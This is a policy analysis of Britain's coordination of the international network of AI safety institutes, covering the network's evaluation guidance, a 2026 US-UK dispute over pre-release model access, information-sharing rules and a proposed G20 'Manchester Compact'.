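Britain dropped "safety" in February, the United States in June and the Network in December, but that order alone does not establish that one change caused the next. The word was also disappearing from places where the British institute had no say. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that it did not appear in the statement on AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued in 2025. The international summits had gone from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and then "Impact" in Delhi. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now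 Demands* (2026) lists the summits' titles beside the British and American name changes, and argues that each shift "has an independent cause". The causes may not have been fully independent, since the new administration in Washington could have influenced several of the shifts at once, including Britain's. The evidence for British responsibility is Kim's remark about British lobbying, which is a separate matter from what Britain called its own institute.

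The other members did not follow Britain in renaming their own institutes either. In July 2026 Singapore and Canada still had AI safety institutes under that name. All ten members were still in the Network, and Britain does not seem to have lost their confidence over the quarrel. When Kim described the failed proposal in July 2025, the members who had turned down the new name were already expecting to work under British leadership. He said that Britain would take over from the United States after November.

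## What can Britain do as coordinator?

Britain became coordinator at the San Diego meeting in December 2025, but the role carries little formal power. According to the UK government, the coordinator helps to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI around the world. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the UK institute, said the institute would concentrate on "supporting partners to develop rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". The government's announcement gives Britain no authority over the other members and mentions no budget or staff.

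The titles suggest that a chair presides over the group and a coordinator organises its work, but neither government seems to have publicly defined either role. The clearest change is that UK AISI promised in February 2026 to lead the drafting of detailed guidance on evaluations before the end of the year.

It is unclear whether Britain will remain coordinator in 2027. The February statement refers to Britain as coordinator "in 2026", and the United States had also served for about a year, which suggests an annual rotation. But the original announcement gives no end date, and in early December 2026 there was no sign of a successor.

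### From agreed principles to a first guide

The February statement listed eight points on which the members agreed:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and state this in their report.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test to match.
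- They should check the quality of the test during design and again once they have results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should state how uncertain the results are and make the test conditions resemble real use.
- They should consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

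Few professional testers would object to any of these points. Several address problems the institutes had encountered in their joint tests, and a government can now use the list to question a report that omits, say, the margin of error. The members found it harder to agree on how much to disclose or where to spend limited money. They left five questions open, and three institutes had published papers on them by July.

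| Open question | Paper published by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models? | None |
| What should evaluators prioritise? | France |
| What information should they share? | Canada |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |
| How should they test whole AI systems? | Singapore |

The French institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first who will make the decision that the test will inform and which results would change it, then to run a light test and go further only if it finds something. The Canadian paper argues for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as test questions on chemical weapons or methods of defeating a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because developers may train later models on them.

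Singapore's paper discusses the difference between a model and a system. A bank's customer-service assistant, for instance, is a system that combines a model with instructions, software tools and access to records, and it can fail in ways the model alone would not. The paper recommends testing systems in realistic environments and measuring both the results and how the system reached them.

UK AISI said the members would meet at the India AI Impact Summit to compare lessons and agree priorities, but it reported no result from that meeting in its later account of the year's work. The members' main product was their first best-practice guidance, which they completed in July when they met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. According to UK AISI, the guidance covers objectives and benchmarks, the comparability of results, capability elicitation, and how to run tests and keep logs.

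The advice on objectives matters because a model's score depends on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of it, as the pilot test showed. If the tester writes down the test's purpose in advance, nobody can easily pass off a low score from a test of ordinary use as evidence that determined attackers would also get little from the model.

The guidance also tells testers to repeat their capability elicitation. A tester runs the model and checks the logs for failures caused by problems in the set-up, such as an unclear instruction or the misnamed file in the Network's agent tests. The tester then fixes these problems and runs the model again, until further changes make little difference or the purpose of the test requires no more elicitation. But a tester who keeps adjusting the set-up on the same questions may end up with one that suits only those questions. Holding some questions back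 for the final run reduces this risk.

The intended readers are third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. They complement the institutes, which cannot test everything, and Britain also has a commercial interest in them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that, with the right policies, the British industry for checking AI systems could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The industry now adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. They argue that Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software, could lower new firms' costs, and shared guidance would also help these firms by giving customers something to compare them against.

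The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a publication from the American standards agency, and adds advice for third-party evaluators on subjects such as elicitation. Using an American source makes it harder to credit the content to Britain, but it was probably good coordination, because an American official can hardly dismiss the guidance as a foreign attempt at regulation when much of its basis is American. The members plan to work next on best practice for testing agents.

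No evaluator has to follow what the Network's members agree on. Adan and colleagues pointed out before the launch that the Network "is not a standard-setting body", although agreement among its members could feed into formal standards elsewhere. They proposed a stronger structure, with voting rights for core members, a joint fund and a secretariat in which Britain and the United States would probably hold permanent seats. The coordinator's role is much weaker, so Britain still depends on persuasion.

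### The dispute over access to models

Britain's standing among the other institutes rests partly on its early access to the leading models, and in September 2026 it lost some of that access. The loss became public on 9 September, when *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time. When Anthropic announced the model, it said that only a set of American organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

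Politico reported the reason on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

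A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The American official's account of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with the British institute's record. If the policy had applied to every new model, the institute must have received Anthropic's previous models after an American review but before release. That is possible, but the US government may also have tightened its policy and chosen to describe the new version as long-standing. Stan notes that, according to Bloomberg, the US government had stopped Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

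Both companies released new models on 22 September, two days before the Politico article. Kelly, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), identifies them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and treats them as the models in dispute. If so, Britain lost the chance to find faults while the developers could still correct them before release. Testing after release can establish what a model does, but by then people may already be exploiting its faults.

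On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the newspaper's claim that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes. The institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

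Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph articles. The interruption lasted longer. Anthropic had already left the British out by 9 September, so in its case the interruption lasted at least a month.

The dispute exposed two weaknesses in Britain's position. First, only legislation could give the UK institute the power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Second, a law might not be enough. Britain could make access a condition of doing business in the country, but an American company would then face both a British demand and an American instruction to refuse it.

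The other weakness is that the Network gave Britain no visible help. It connects testing institutes, while the request came from a security office in the White House, and press accounts credit the reversal to a minister's lobbying. This problem may grow. By November the American institute had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Good relations between British and American scientists help Britain less if people senior to the scientists make the decisions that matter to it.

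Much of the coordinator's work could continue through another interruption in access, because joint tests on open-weight models and a guide to good testing don't require a company's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute work more on subjects that depend less on early access, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think it could act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. A prolonged loss of access would still do harm, because methods that testers have tried only on older models may fail on newer ones, and the other members would have less reason to look to Britain for advice.

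### What should Britain share with the other members?

When the UK institute does test a model early, it has to decide how much to tell its partners, a choice the Network's mission statement leaves to each member. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) suggests asking two questions about any information that would build trust, agreement or skills if shared. The first is whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the answer to both is clearly no, the institute should share the information. If either answer is yes, it should withhold the information from the Network, though perhaps not from a close ally. Doubtful cases need individual judgement.

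| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research findings, detailed test methods, forecasts of AI capabilities, test results once a model is public |
| Withhold by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, trained model parameters, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

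Thurnherr argues that sharing would help Britain as well as its partners. When institutes use similar methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Partners that receive methods early can contribute their own research instead of repeating British work. Adan and colleagues add that sharing results would keep every member informed even if only a few can test the models themselves. This matters most to a country such as Kenya, whose citizens may use a model that its government cannot examine.

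The main argument against wider sharing is that the institute could lose its access. A company that gives test results to one government may refuse to do so again if nine other governments receive them. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. A detailed method for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may help an attacker, and even a result alone can show rivals which line of research is promising. Thurnherr also warns that institutes which share everything may all adopt the same methods and so make the same mistakes.

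These objections are strong before a model's release but weaker afterwards, when the company has less to hide and people in all the member countries may be exposed to the model's dangers. A reasonable rule would be to send members the main findings soon after release and withhold anything that would help an attacker. This is close to the Canadian institute's "selective disclosure". Under Britain's coordination, the Network has been more cautious still, publishing mostly standards and methods, the kind of information that Thurnherr thinks institutes should share by default.

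Thurnherr assumed that Britain and the United States were in much the same position, both having privileged access and deciding what to share with other countries. Thurnherr did note that either institute might lose its advantage, and in September 2026 Britain was one of the countries depending on what another chose to share. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before letting partners see a model, and Britain might use the same kind of argument to withhold a result from Kenya or Singapore.

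A coordinator could reduce the risk by arranging safer ways to share. Adan and colleagues proposed secure procedures for exchanging information and, later, a central body to handle it. Their model was the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. They also thought that some methods for testing national security risks should go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. That would favour Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, the Network members that belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This restriction would make leaks less likely but leave the other six members out of the most important conversations, and Britain would have to coordinate both groups.

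### The Manchester Compact

Britain's largest plan for international cooperation on AI relies on the G20 group of major economies rather than the Network. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

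Under the plan, the UK institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The announcement does not mention the Network, even though Britain was coordinating it at the time and the Network had completed its guidance for independent evaluators only four months earlier.

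The G20 and the Network have different members, which may explain the omission. China and India belong to the G20 but not the Network, while Singapore and Kenya belong to the Network but have no G20 seats of their own. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), an article for the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on global safeguards through the G20 but needs both the United States and China on board. Of those two countries, only the United States belongs to the Network.

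The Network could still be useful to the Compact. If G20 leaders agree that independent experts should check developers, someone will have to define a competent check, and the Network's guidance is a ready starting point. How much danger governments should accept is a harder question. Adan and colleagues thought the Network should not address it because it concerns values more than evidence, so a political forum such as the G20 is a better place to decide it.

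If Britain combined the Network with the Compact, it could lose American cooperation in both. The American institute takes part in a network for measurement, and President Trump, as Butcher notes, has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. If Washington came to see the Network's guidance as a first draft of binding rules, it might stop helping to write that guidance. Keeping the Network out of the Compact avoids this risk, but it leaves Singapore, which has done as much of the joint testing as anyone, with no assured say in the standards Britain takes to the G20.
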